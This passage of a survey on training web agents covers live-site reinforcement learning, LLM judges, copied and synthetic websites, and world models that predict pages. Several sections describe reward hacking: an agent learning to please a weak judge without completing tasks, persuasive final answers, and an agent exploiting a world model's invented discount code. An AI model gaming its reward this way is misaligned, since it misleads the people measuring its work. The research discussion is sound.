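Live attempts take a lot of resources to collect, which is a reason to reuse each batch for several rounds of updates. Two rounds worked better than one. With three, the training reward stayed high, but the evaluation success rate peaked early and then declined.

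### Better results in fewer steps

The researchers tested the agent on three benchmarks of live websites. WebVoyager has 595 tasks on popular sites, Online-Mind2Web has 300 longer tasks on 136 sites, and DeepShop has 150 shopping tasks with several conditions each. The table shows success rates in percent.

| | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 39.3 |
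| After imitation | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 52.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the demonstrator | 66.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 | 62.3 |

The small agent eventually scored higher than the model it had imitated, which has nearly 60 times as many parameters. Starting with an 8-billion-parameter model made little difference to the final result. The 8-billion-parameter agent's average score rose from 48.0% to 56.7% with imitation and then to 68.7%.

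These tests used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable, so an agent in an ordinary browser would probably do worse.

The demonstrations mattered most for hard tasks. On the hardest part of Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning added 22.3 percentage points when it started from the imitation-trained model, but only 2.3 when it started from the original model.

Over the first 80 iterations, the average number of steps per task fell from 14.0 to 8.9, while the success rate rose. The WebShop agent also took shorter routes after reinforcement learning, but it got fewer of the product options right. In OpenWebRL, a step is one response from the model, which can contain several actions, so the agent may partly have learned to put more actions into each response. However, the text in an average attempt also shrank, from 10,900 tokens to 7,900.

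Individual responses got longer at the same time, mostly at difficult moments. The researchers searched the agent's reasoning for phrases typical of four patterns, such as summing up earlier attempts or diagnosing a CAPTCHA or other block. The share of steps that diagnosed a block rose from 14.2% to 23.7%, and their average length rose from 273 to 440 tokens. Steps with none of the four patterns grew only from 282 to 325 tokens. An agent has little reason to learn to deal with blocks when it trains on a private copy of a website.

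### A judge in place of a checker

An attempt gets a reward of 1 only if the agent follows the required format, gives a final answer and receives a favourable verdict from the judge. An attempt that runs out of steps gets 0 without being judged. One that ends because of repeated format errors gets −1.

The judge receives the task, the final answer, the list of actions with the browser's text reports, and three recent screenshots. In the flight task, those screenshots would show the passenger form, the payment page and the confirmation. The list with the $239 and $264 fares appeared earlier, so the judge could confirm that the agent had bought a ticket but would have trouble establishing that it was the cheapest refundable one. A checker with access to the airline's database could compare the fares directly.

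GPT-4.1 was the default judge. A typical run needed 43,200 calls and cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per verdict. To avoid this cost, the researchers trained a judge with 8 billion parameters on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had labelled. An agent trained with the smaller judge averaged 68.3% on the three benchmarks, compared with 68.4% for one trained with GPT-4.1.

On 500 other attempts, the small judge gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 in 89.8% of cases, more than GPT-4o or a larger open model did. But GPT-4.1 supplied the labels for both the training and this test, so the figure measures agreement with GPT-4.1, not accuracy. If GPT-4.1 judges 85% of attempts correctly, the small judge could be correct on anywhere from about 75% to 95% of them, depending on how many of their disagreements are GPT-4.1's mistakes.

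The small judge looked worse when the researchers tested it against human labels. They used AgentRewardBench, the set of expert-labelled attempts on which Lù and colleagues tested official checkers.

| | Accepted attempts that were real successes | Real successes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Official checkers | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Small judge | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 68.1% | 80.3% |

The small judge misses fewer successes than the checkers do, but more than a quarter of the attempts it accepts are failures, and an agent could learn to exploit these errors. AgentRewardBench may understate how well the judge does on OpenWebRL's own attempts, because its recordings come from other agents and lack most of the text reports the judge normally reads.

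The researchers also tried Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without special training, which led to reward hacking. The training reward rose higher than with the other judges, but the success rate in evaluation was substantially lower. The agent got better at producing attempts that this judge accepted and worse at completing tasks. The trained judge has the same number of parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the failure.

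The final answer is one likely route for reward hacking, because the agent writes it and the judge reads it. A confident answer might get a favourable verdict without support in the screenshots, and training would then reinforce such answers, even if the agent had no intention to deceive. Unlike WebGPT, OpenWebRL has no penalty for drifting from the imitation-trained model, so it depends more on the quality of its judge.

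Judged by the training reward alone, the run would have seemed to be going well. The benchmark scores in the table above are better evidence than the judge's verdicts because they come from o4-mini and GPT-4o, which were not used to train the agent.

### What the agent has to remember

OpenWebRL includes several experiments that vary the agent's context, which in POMDP terms is the history $H_t$ that the policy uses to choose its next action. All runs started from the same imitation-trained model and allowed 15 steps per attempt. The table shows success rates in percent.

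| Context | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| Two screenshots instead of one | 68.2 | 65.3 | 59.3 |
| No text reports on actions | 64.9 | 57.0 | 56.7 |
| No past reasoning | 55.5 | 41.3 | 54.7 |

Removing the agent's past reasoning caused the largest drop, 23.7 points on Online-Mind2Web. Since the old screenshots are gone, the reasoning is often the only record of what earlier pages contained. In the flight task, for example, the fact that the $148 ticket isn't refundable would stay in the agent's context only if the agent had written it down.

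On Online-Mind2Web, the model without past reasoning scored 41.3% after reinforcement learning, below the 47.0% it had reached from imitation alone with the full context. Part of the drop may have occurred because the demonstrations had taught the model to act with its earlier reasoning in view, which the experiment then removed. The drop might be smaller for a model that had never had its earlier reasoning available.

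The text reports add facts about the current state that the screenshot may not show, such as which field is active or whether a click did anything. Without them, the agent lost 8.0 points on Online-Mind2Web and somewhat less on the other two benchmarks. With 300 tasks, the standard error of a score near 65% is about 2.8 points, so a single drop of this size is suggestive at best. The drops on all three benchmarks together are stronger evidence.

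Adding a second screenshot did not consistently improve results. The score rose by 0.3 points on Online-Mind2Web and fell on the other two benchmarks, while training compute increased from about 240 GPU-hours to 400. A screenshot of the previous page seems to add little once the agent has described that page in its own words.

### How long an attempt may last

The researchers trained their agent in two stages. For the first 90 iterations an attempt could last up to 15 steps, and for another 50 it could last up to 30. They also trained with fixed limits:

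| Steps allowed during training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6 | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| 15 | 70.1 | 65.0 | 63.3 |
| 30 | 66.7 | 65.4 | 63.3 |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 |

A limit of 10 steps hurt performance on Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, which have longer tasks, but not on WebVoyager. The large demonstrator model took an average of 8.0 steps on WebVoyager, 11.5 on Online-Mind2Web and 14.2 on DeepShop. With a limit of 10, an agent runs out of steps on many of the longer tasks, so it rarely gets a reward for the longer attempts those tasks require.

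Allowing 30 steps from the start brought no clear benefit and led to worse results on WebVoyager. The researchers think a medium limit keeps early exploration stable. OpenWebRL's objective may contribute to the problem because it doesn't divide by the number of turns, so a 30-step failure has twice the influence of one that the software stops after 15.

The two-stage schedule had the best score on every benchmark, but its lead over the fixed 15-step limit was 2.0 points on Online-Mind2Web and 0.7 on DeepShop, which could easily be due to chance. It also included 50 extra iterations. If the runs with fixed limits stopped at 90 iterations, some of the difference could come from longer training.

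The step limit matters less in testing than in training. Allowing the 8-billion-parameter agent 50 steps instead of 30 raised its average test score only from 68.7% to 69.2%.

### MolmoWeb before and after reinforcement learning

The American research institute Ai2 trained its MolmoWeb agent by imitation. *MolmoWeb*, by Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, describes a training set of more than 100,000 synthetic trajectories and over 30,000 human demonstrations. The Decoder's *AI2's fully open web agent MolmoWeb navigates the web using only screenshots* reports that the project used no reinforcement learning. OpenWebRL's 4-billion-parameter agent, trained with 412 demonstrations, scored 67.0% on Online-Mind2Web against 35.3% for the larger MolmoWeb model, but MolmoWeb led on WebVoyager, 78.2% to 74.1%. The two projects started from different base models, so the training method may not be the only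 reason for the gap.

On 2 December 2026 Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2, a successor that does use reinforcement learning. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) describes a family of agents for long browsing tasks, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The agents learn first from two rounds of imitation, then through GRPO on live websites. According to *Ai2 deelt het complete recept van een AI-agent die zelf websites bedient* (WATTBA, 2026), the model learns from finished attempts while other browsers are still running, which makes each training step about three times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judges each attempt.

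The agent's context is smaller than OpenWebRL's, with only the task, the current screenshot and a text record of the last 30 actions. The agent takes one action per turn. According to Local Model Watch's *Ai2のMolmoWeb2-9B* (2026), the training did not focus on logins or payments, and Ai2 asks users not to give the agent passwords or payment details. So even a very recent agent trained on live websites has had little practice at the last steps of booking a flight.

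Reinforcement learning raised the largest model's success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 64.8% to 75.3%. On Odysseys, a benchmark of long browsing tasks, the share of tasks completed perfectly rose from 37.8% to 46.0%, according to Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8% on Online-Mind2Web and 44.5% on Odysseys.

Ai2's technical report also contains lower scores for the same model in an appendix. *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, cites them as 63.0% on Online-Mind2Web, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.3% to 68.3%, and 34.5% on Odysseys. The agent beats Claude Opus 4.6 on both benchmarks if the headline scores are used, but loses on both if the appendix scores are used. The forum post suggests that Ai2 used different test settings for the two sets of scores. This is a guess, but the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the difference,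 because the headline score of 75.3% lies well outside the interval.

The main result on Online-Mind2Web has another weakness, because GPT-6 Luna was the judge in both training and testing. If the agent learned to exploit this judge's mistakes, its test score would rise along with its reward. OpenWebRL used other judges for its benchmark scores, which gives some protection against this.

But changing the judge can make scores hard to compare. Local Model Watch reports that OpenWebRL's 8-billion-parameter agent scored only 28.3% on Online-Mind2Web when Ai2 tested it with GPT-6 Luna as the judge. Its developers had measured 67.0% with o4-mini as the judge. GPT-6 Luna may be much stricter, or the agent may have learned habits that only some judges accept. The websites had also changed since the developers' test, and Ai2 may have run the agent in a browser that sites blocked more often. Having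 both judges score the same recorded attempts would show how much of the 39-point gap comes from the judge.

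## WebHarbor: training on copies of websites

When an agent trains on live websites, the companies that run them may block it, redesign their pages or sell out of a product halfway through training. In *WebHarbor*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured these problems in two common benchmarks. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and changes to websites had made 22% of WebVoyager's tasks out of date. The team's alternative is a set of 153 working copies of real sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and YouTube. In November 2026, the team reported training an agent on these copies with the same starting model, objective and judge as OpenWebRL.

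### What a copy makes possible

Each copy has its own database. The software resets the site by restoring a saved original of that database, which takes 6.7 seconds on average, with a median of 6 seconds. Every attempt gets a private copy of the site, so an agent could buy the last $239 seat in each of five attempts at the flight task.

Copies also let the agent practise tasks that require a login. None of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks requires one, and only one of WebVoyager's 643 tasks involves signing in. WebHarbor's sites come with test accounts that already hold orders, bookings and saved items. Of its 3,518 tasks, 32% require signing in and 36% make a lasting change to the site. In one Airbnb task, the agent signs in, compares the two cheapest cultural tours in New York, books the cheaper one for three guests and reports the confirmation code. Because the site is a copy, the booking costs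 no money and doesn't reserve a real tour.

A checker can then compare the database before and after the attempt. It requires the requested changes and rejects changes to unrelated records.

### How the team built the sites

WebHarbor starts with a set of tasks and builds only what those tasks need, because copying all of a site like Amazon would be impractical. A coding agent explores the real site in a browser, then writes a web application with a small database and locally stored images. It attempts each task on the copy, adds the first missing page or form it encounters, resets the copy and tries again.

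A finished copy of a website can still make tasks too easy. If a search returns only one product, the agent can pick it without checking the price or size. The coding agent is therefore instructed to include at least five near misses per task, each failing exactly one of the conditions, and to remove answers from product names and search results. Otherwise, reinforcement learning would strengthen these shortcuts.

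Coding agents were poor judges of their own work. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. Human reviewers therefore compared every copy with the original, carried out its tasks and sent any defects back to the coding agents to fix. A site typically went through two or three rounds of one to two hours each, which adds up to roughly 300 to 900 hours of review for the whole collection. The project took 57 contributors about five months.

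The copies still simplify some features, such as interactive maps and live price tickers, which may be static. To test whether the copies are realistic enough to rank agents, the team compared four agents on WebVoyager's live sites and on copies of the same sites. All four scored higher on the copies, by 4.4 to 18.8 percentage points, but their order stayed the same. The order would match by chance one time in 24, so this is encouraging but modest evidence.

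### The same starting model, trained on copies

The experiment began with the 4-billion-parameter model that OpenWebRL had trained by imitation. OpenWebRL had then trained it further on 2,102 tasks across 704 live sites, whereas the WebHarbor team used 2,288 tasks on 123 of its copies. The team kept OpenWebRL's version of GRPO, its browser tools and its reward, which was based on GPT-4.1's judgment of each attempt. This kept the two training methods similar, but it meant that the reward didn't use the database checkers, one of the main advantages of copies.

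The table shows success rates in percent.

| Test | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, live | 60.2 | 74.1 | 81.2 |
| Online-Mind2Web, live | 47.0 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| Average of the two live tests | 53.6 | 70.6 | 75.8 |
| WebArena | 26.1 | 20.4 | 28.8 |
| WebHarbor's test tasks, by checker | 29.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |
| WebHarbor's test tasks, by judge | 35.5 | 25.7 | 41.5 |

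What the agent learned on the copies carried over to real websites. WebVoyager is better evidence of this than Online-Mind2Web, because the team kept the copies of WebVoyager's 15 sites out of training. All 123 training sites were copies of sites in Online-Mind2Web, so the agent may have done better on that benchmark because it knew the layouts, although its training tasks were new.

The gains over the starting model are much smaller when a checker scores the tasks: 2.7 percentage points on WebArena and 0.9 on WebHarbor's own test. One possible reason is that training with a judge taught the agent to satisfy judges more than to complete tasks. GPT-4.1 was the judge for both training and WebVoyager, so this problem is most likely to affect the WebVoyager result. The checkers may also be too strict. The judge for WebHarbor's own test is an agent that can inspect the site's database, so a persuasive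 final answer alone shouldn't be enough to pass, and the gain under that judge was still 6.0 points.

The best models nearly solve the test tasks, so the collection is now more useful for training small agents than for ranking the strongest ones. In the paper's table, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.7% by checker and 95.4% by judge, though the text gives both scores as above 95%. The team chose the 306 test tasks partly because the checker and judge agreed on them in trial runs, which removed many tasks on which the two disagreed.

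### Blocked tasks and the live-web baseline

The 5.2-point lead on the live web is less certain than it looks because the scores come from two papers that treat blocked tasks differently. The WebHarbor team measured its own agent but took the other two agents' scores from OpenWebRL's paper. *WebHarbor* excludes invalid attempts, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA, from its success rate. *OpenWebRL* reported the official success rate, measured with its CAPTCHA-solving browser service, and treats the success rate excluding blocked tasks as a separate measure.

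A small number of remaining blocks could account for the lead of the agent trained on copies. If websites still blocked 5% of OpenWebRL's attempts on Online-Mind2Web, excluding those attempts would raise its score from 67.0% to about 70.5%, level with that agent. On WebVoyager, about 9% of attempts would have to be blocked to close the gap. The difference could also go the other way. In one of OpenWebRL's own experiments, with another judge and no browser service, the success rate excluding blocked tasks was only a little over 50% on Online-Mind2Web.

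The WebVoyager tests also differ in their tasks and judge. OpenWebRL used a cleaned-up set of 595 tasks with GPT-4o as the judge, while WebHarbor describes the original 643 tasks and used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

A smaller comparison in the WebHarbor paper gives an idea of how much this matters. All three agents had valid attempts on only 139 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks, and 128 of those were requests for information. On these 128 tasks, the agent trained on copies beat the starting model by 15.1 points. In the table above, which mixes scores from two papers, that lead is 23.4 points. The tasks aren't the same, but the eight-point difference is larger than the lead over OpenWebRL that the table is meant to show.

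Excluding blocked tasks also removes the situations in which live training should help most, since OpenWebRL's agent had practised dealing with blocks.

Training on copies appears to have worked about as well as training on live sites. The team trained only one model, with 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the result holds for larger ones. The result is unlikely to come from a poor understanding of OpenWebRL's method, since the two papers share five authors.

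### Why live training lowered the WebArena score

The WebArena result has a firmer basis because the sites are self-hosted and the same official checkers scored all the agents. The percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Site | Tasks | Starting model | Trained on live sites | Trained on copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 55 | 20 | 16 | 18 |
| Shop administration | 57 | 14 | 12 | 19 |
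| Forum | 26 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| GitLab | 56 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Map | 32 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 226 | 59 | 46 | 65 |

The agent completed 13 fewer WebArena tasks after training on live sites and six more after training on copies. The gain of six could easily be chance, so the advantage of training on copies comes mostly from avoiding the drop seen with live sites.

The WebHarbor team attributes the difference to what the agents practised. On live sites, the agent mostly earns its reward by finding a fact and reporting it. It rarely has to fill in a long form, save it and check that the change went through. OpenWebRL's agent also learned to finish in fewer steps, which is useful for looking up a price but means it may stop before saving the last form in a longer task.

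The results by type of task partly support this. On WebArena, the agent trained on copies led the one trained on live sites by 21.4 percentage points on transactions. On tasks that change a site's state, it led by 10.5 points, only slightly more than its overall lead of 8.4. The results by site fit less well. Live training halved the score on the map, where typical tasks ask for routes and travel times, but left the score on GitLab unchanged. With so few tasks per site, chance may explain some of this, but a lack of practice with lasting changes probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two agents.

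The step limit is another possible explanation. OpenWebRL limited training attempts to 15 steps at first and 30 later, whereas attempts on the copies could last 50 steps, the same limit as in the WebArena test. The experiment also changed both the tasks and the websites. Training an agent on the copies with only information tasks would show which change mattered.

Practice at signing in seems to have helped. WebArena normally starts the agent already signed in. When the team instead put the username and password in the task, the agent trained on copies dropped 2.7 points, to 26.1%, while the starting model dropped 4.9 points, to 21.2%. The exception was the forum, where the agent trained on copies solved one task, down from seven.

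### Recorded and generated sites

Human review is slow, and other projects have tried to do without it. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, uses two automatic methods. One records and replays a site's traffic, as in World of Bits. Modern sites make this harder because their requests contain timestamps and session codes that change on every visit, so the same click no longer matches the saved request. Their software therefore replays each recording, finds the requests that fail to match and writes rules for ignoring the parts that changed. The researchers kept a recording only if an agent could complete the task with the network switched off, which left 15,600 recorded environments.

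The other method uses a coding agent to invent websites. Each request combines a skill, such as picking a date, with a type of business and a visual style. When the researchers left out the business and the style, the sites all looked alike. The agent wrote about 2,800 sites, which have no server database and keep data such as a shopping cart in the browser's storage. They reset in 50 to 150 milliseconds, far faster than WebHarbor's copies, but they can't reproduce a workflow that depends on a real server.

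Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on three live benchmarks from 24.8% to 35.6%. Part of this gain came from imitating 51,700 successful attempts by a larger model. On Online-Mind2Web, the model trained on generated sites scored 39.2%, and the one trained on recordings of real sites scored 35.3%. The model trained on recordings scored slightly higher on shopping tasks, 35.8% to 34.2%, but that difference is within the variation between runs. Generated sites therefore worked at least as well as recordings, perhaps because they still load a page when the agent leaves the expected route. Mixing the two kinds didn't improve the results.

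Apple has since used these environments to help train a single model that operates phones, desktop computers and websites. In *MintAct* (Gao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), 10,000 of the model's reinforcement learning tasks came from the generated sites. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 39.1% on Online-Mind2Web, almost the same as the model specialized for the web.

### Rebuilding a site from its address

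*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automates the kind of reconstruction that WebHarbor's contributors supervised by hand. Starting from a web address, one agent records the site's pages, images and responses to clicks, then builds a local copy. A second agent, which can't edit the code, compares the copy with the recordings. If the recordings show how a button should work and the copy's button works differently, the first agent repairs the code. If the recordings are inconclusive, the first agent returns to the real site to observe the button again.

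The second agent serves the same purpose as WebHarbor's human reviewers. In 229 pairs of reports, the builder passed its own work 219 times, but the independent check found discrepancies in 39 pairs.

The system produced 244 sites and 12,984 tasks. Recorded model costs averaged $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and the cost of running the system. For five sites that both projects had copied, human judges compared pages without knowing which project had made them. They preferred *WebAnything*'s version of 12 pages and rated two as ties. But its copies passed only 63.3% of the interaction tests, compared with 76.7% for WebHarbor's. The interaction tests probably matter more for reinforcement learning, because a button that looks right but does nothing teaches the agent the wrong transition.

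The researchers tested their sites only with imitation learning. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,856 recorded attempts raised its success rate on WebArena Verified by 13.3 percentage points. This shows that the sites can supply useful demonstrations, but not how well they would work for learning by trial and error.

Imitation learning can also carry over from websites that aren't copies of particular real ones. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) built 65 linked websites and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 3,100 short demonstrations of single skills, such as dragging a slider. When a second copy of the model, not trained on these demonstrations, split each task into such steps, success rose by 16.1 points on Online-Mind2Web and 20.0 on WebVoyager. Without this planner, the skills didn't translate into completing whole tasks.

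### Synthetic sites with checked tasks

Invented websites can contain impossible tasks, for example because a link leads nowhere or a form that the task needs doesn't exist. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 sites written by a language model and found that only 48.6% of the tasks were feasible. An agent trained with GRPO would learn nothing from the infeasible ones.

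The system describes each site as a set of pages, links, database records and tasks. It uses fixed rules to check for problems such as dead links, and language models to check for contradictions and missing steps. It then repairs the most serious defects and checks the site again. The fixed rules alone raised the share of feasible tasks to 53.2%, while the full process raised it to 94.8%. People completed 91.4% of the tasks on the repaired sites, compared with 36.9% before the repairs.

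The database also makes it possible to reward progress at every step:

$$r_k = \mathbf{1}[\text{task complete}] + \alpha\big(\Psi(s_{k+1}) - \Psi(s_k)\big) - \kappa\,\epsilon_k - \eta.$$

Here $\Psi$ is the weighted share of the task's conditions that the state satisfies, such as having created the right order. The term $\epsilon_k$ is 1 if the simulator rejects an invalid change to the database, and $\eta$ is a small penalty per step. The weights $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are fixed. The agent never sees the database or the conditions. The separate reward for completing the task gives the agent an incentive to finish it rather than nearly finish it.

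The researchers used PPO to train a small policy, with fewer than 10 million parameters, and tested it on synthetic sites it hadn't seen. It succeeded on 58.7% of tasks with the full method and on 42.6% when it received no reward for progress. Without the check that tasks were feasible, it succeeded on 38.5%, so impossible tasks lowered its success rate more than sparse reward did. Training on the repaired sites also improved the policy's results on WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++.

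## WebWorld: a model that predicts the next page

On live websites and working copies of them, a server computes the page that follows each click. A language model can write that page instead, with no website running. Given a product page and a click on "Add to cart", it writes a page with one item in the cart.

A learned transition model, usually known as a world model, learns from recorded pages and actions to predict what comes next:

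$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim \hat{P}_\phi(\,\cdot \mid H_t, a_t).$$

The hats mark predictions, and $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters, which are separate from the policy's. Single-turn text generation doesn't need such a model, because the next state is always the text so far plus one token. A website's response depends on code and a database that the agent can't see, so a model can only estimate it from examples. The policy gradient doesn't require this estimate, so the model's purpose is to let an agent practise without running a website.

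### How WebWorld learned

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to predict pages from the open web. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t} \log \hat{P}_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t),$$

which is supervised fine-tuning with the roles reversed. An agent learns to write the actions and takes the pages as input, while WebWorld learns to write the pages and takes the actions as input.

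The training data came from several sources:

| Source | Examples | Share by file size |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that click and type at random for 3 to 10 steps | 293,511 | 43% |
| Agents exploring with their own goals, for up to 30 steps | 38,356 | 20% |
| Agents carrying out set tasks, successes only | 94,001 | 16% |
| Recordings from other projects | 37,568 | 1% |
| Episodes converted to HTML, XML and other formats | 47,855 | 8% |
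| Chat, questions and answers, and descriptions of page changes | 547,758 | 11% |

The paper claims more than a million real-world interactions, but over half of the examples are in the last row. Measured by size, though, most of the data is web episodes.

Some exploring agents were told to create sequences in which later pages depend on earlier choices, such as selecting size M, then blue, then adding the item to the cart. Three of the four exploration prompts forbade payments, so the training data probably contains few pages that follow a click on "Pay".

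WebWorld normally writes the whole next page as an accessibility tree, the shortened page format that many WebArena agents use. It can also produce HTML, XML or Markdown, or describe the change in words. A second training stage with only 1,000 examples taught it to reason about an action's effect before writing the page.

### How accurate the pages are

Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge predictions in two ways. For the factuality score, GPT-4o compares the predicted page with the real one and scores it from 0 to 1 on whether it shows the action's main effect. For the "Web Turing" score, GPT-4o sees both pages without labels and picks the more realistic one. A score of 50% would mean GPT-4o can't tell the pages apart.

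The largest WebWorld model averaged 71.0% for factuality, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1 at 71.3%. The Qwen model of the same size without WebWorld's training scored 40.1%, partly because it didn't follow the required formats. The 8-billion-parameter WebWorld model scored 70.1% for factuality and 42.2% on the Turing test.

The factuality score is lenient because the judge has instructions to ignore minor differences in content. A list of refundable flights could score well even with the wrong fares, which would make it useless for the flight task.

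The paper also describes simulations of more than 30 steps, but its test of long episodes doesn't establish that these simulations stay accurate. For episodes of more than ten steps, the model received the full history of real pages and predicted the next one. The largest model scored 77.0%. This shows that it can use a long history, but in a simulation that history would consist of its own predictions, including any mistakes.

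### Agents trained on predicted pages

To produce training data for agents, Xiao and colleagues removed the details from tasks such as "Book a flight to London on March 15th." An agent pursued the vaguer goal in WebWorld, and a language model then inferred a specific task from what had happened. This order makes sense because a travel site invented by WebWorld may not have a flight to London on that date. The agent then attempted the specific task, and the researchers kept 8,000 successful attempts for agents to imitate.

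| Agent | MiniWoB++, before | After | WebArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.4% | 59.3% | 9.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.9% | 63.2% | 15.1% | 24.3% |

These gains are too large to be chance, but the experiment lacks a comparison with 8,000 attempts on real websites. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller comparison of this kind, with agents trained on 1,000 successful attempts from either WebShop or a model's imitation of it. The two sets worked about equally well, so predicted pages can provide useful demonstrations, at least for a simple shop.

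### Looking ahead before acting

A transition model can also help an agent choose an action without changing its policy. WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, does this at every turn:

1. The agent proposes several actions and discards those that seem irrelevant.
2. A language model describes how the page would change after each remaining action.
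3. GPT-4o scores each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or wrong (0), and the software averages several such scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest score and receives the real next page.

In one example, an agent looking for a disk can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks it.

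With GPT-4o making the predictions, WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web and from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with visual tasks. A search that tried the actions on the actual VisualWebArena sites reached 26.2%, but on the shopping site it took 786 seconds per task, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for an agent that didn't look ahead. The search also had to reset the site to undo actions, which isn't possible on a live site.

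Gu and colleagues then trained their own 7-billion-parameter prediction model on 3.1 million interactions. It came close to GPT-4o, with 35% on Online-Mind2Web and 21.9% on VisualWebArena.

WebDreamer worked best when it looked one step ahead. With two or three steps, it still beat the ordinary agent, but by a smaller margin. The model tended to generate helpful next actions that weren't available on the predicted page, so every option began to look promising.

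The benefit also depends on the agent and the test. When Xiao and colleagues used WebWorld to look ahead on MiniWoB, the score rose from 64.3 to between 64.8 and 67.5, depending on the setup. The smaller gains are well within the margin of error. The researchers concluded that their model was more valuable for producing training data than for looking ahead.

Looking ahead makes the most sense just before an action that the agent can't undo. Li and colleagues had agents in WebShop predict the result of a purchase before making it, and continue shopping if the predicted result was bad. With up to two checks per attempt, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 32.4%, and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. Allowing more checks didn't always help. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50.

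### Reinforcement learning without the website

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) went further and replaced the whole environment during reinforcement learning. In its system, DreamGym, an 8-billion-parameter model predicts both the next page and the reward. The reward is 1 if the model predicts that the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

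The model works with short lists of page elements instead of HTML. Before each prediction, it receives the task, the history and several similar steps from earlier episodes, then reasons about what the agent's action would do. Without this reasoning, the agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 55.8%. The model also writes new variations of tasks that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because GRPO learns the most from them.

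The table gives success rates in percent with GRPO, averaged over three agent models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. All tests used the actual environments.

| Training | Real steps during reinforcement learning | WebShop | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual environment | 80,000 | 64.4 | 6.5 |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.8 | 11.7 |
| DreamGym, then actual environment | 5,000 | 72.5 | 11.6 |

The zero in the second row doesn't count the recorded episodes used to train DreamGym on how the websites behave, about 3,600 for WebShop and 4,800 for WebArena. Even so, the WebShop result is impressive because practice in DreamGym followed by 5,000 real steps beat 80,000 real steps alone.

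The WebArena result is much weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues could run only four sessions at once on the actual sites and reset the sites only after going through all the tasks, so their baseline ran under poor conditions. WebAgent-R1 reached 33.9% on the same 165 test tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on the actual sites. DreamGym's advantage over a badly functioning environment is not evidence that it would beat a good one.

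### A discount code that doesn't exist

Suppose an agent has to buy a certain brand of headphones for less than $50. The first pair in the search results costs $58, and another pair on the second page costs $46. The real shop has no discount codes.

| Step | Action | Predicted page | Real page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the brand | First pair, $58 | The same |
| 2 | Open the first pair | Product page, $58 | The same |
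| 3 | Add it to the cart | Cart, $58, "15% off with SAVE15" | Cart, $58 |
| 4 | Enter SAVE15 | Code accepted, total $49.30 | "Invalid code" |
| 5 | Buy | Order confirmed, reward 1 | Order confirmed at $58, reward 0 |

The model makes only one independent mistake, at step 3. The later pages look consistent because they follow from the cart it invented. A test that supplied the real history before every prediction could miss the problem, because the model might handle an invalid code correctly when the cart doesn't advertise one.

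Training can turn this occasional mistake into a habit. If one of eight attempts succeeds with the invented code and the other seven fail, GRPO gives every action in the successful attempt an advantage of 2.65. The agent becomes more likely to enter SAVE15, perhaps even when no page mentions it. If the transition model then accepts the code, the agent can earn reward without looking at the second page of results. This is reward hacking that exploits the transition model's errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the same danger in planning, where a search may select a plan that works only because of the model's errors.

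Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. Their data preparation may have contributed. It removed steps in which an action had no visible effect and kept only successful attempts at set tasks, so the model had few examples of ineffective actions to learn from.

### How far the errors spread

Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how much a policy's expected reward can differ between the real and predicted environments:

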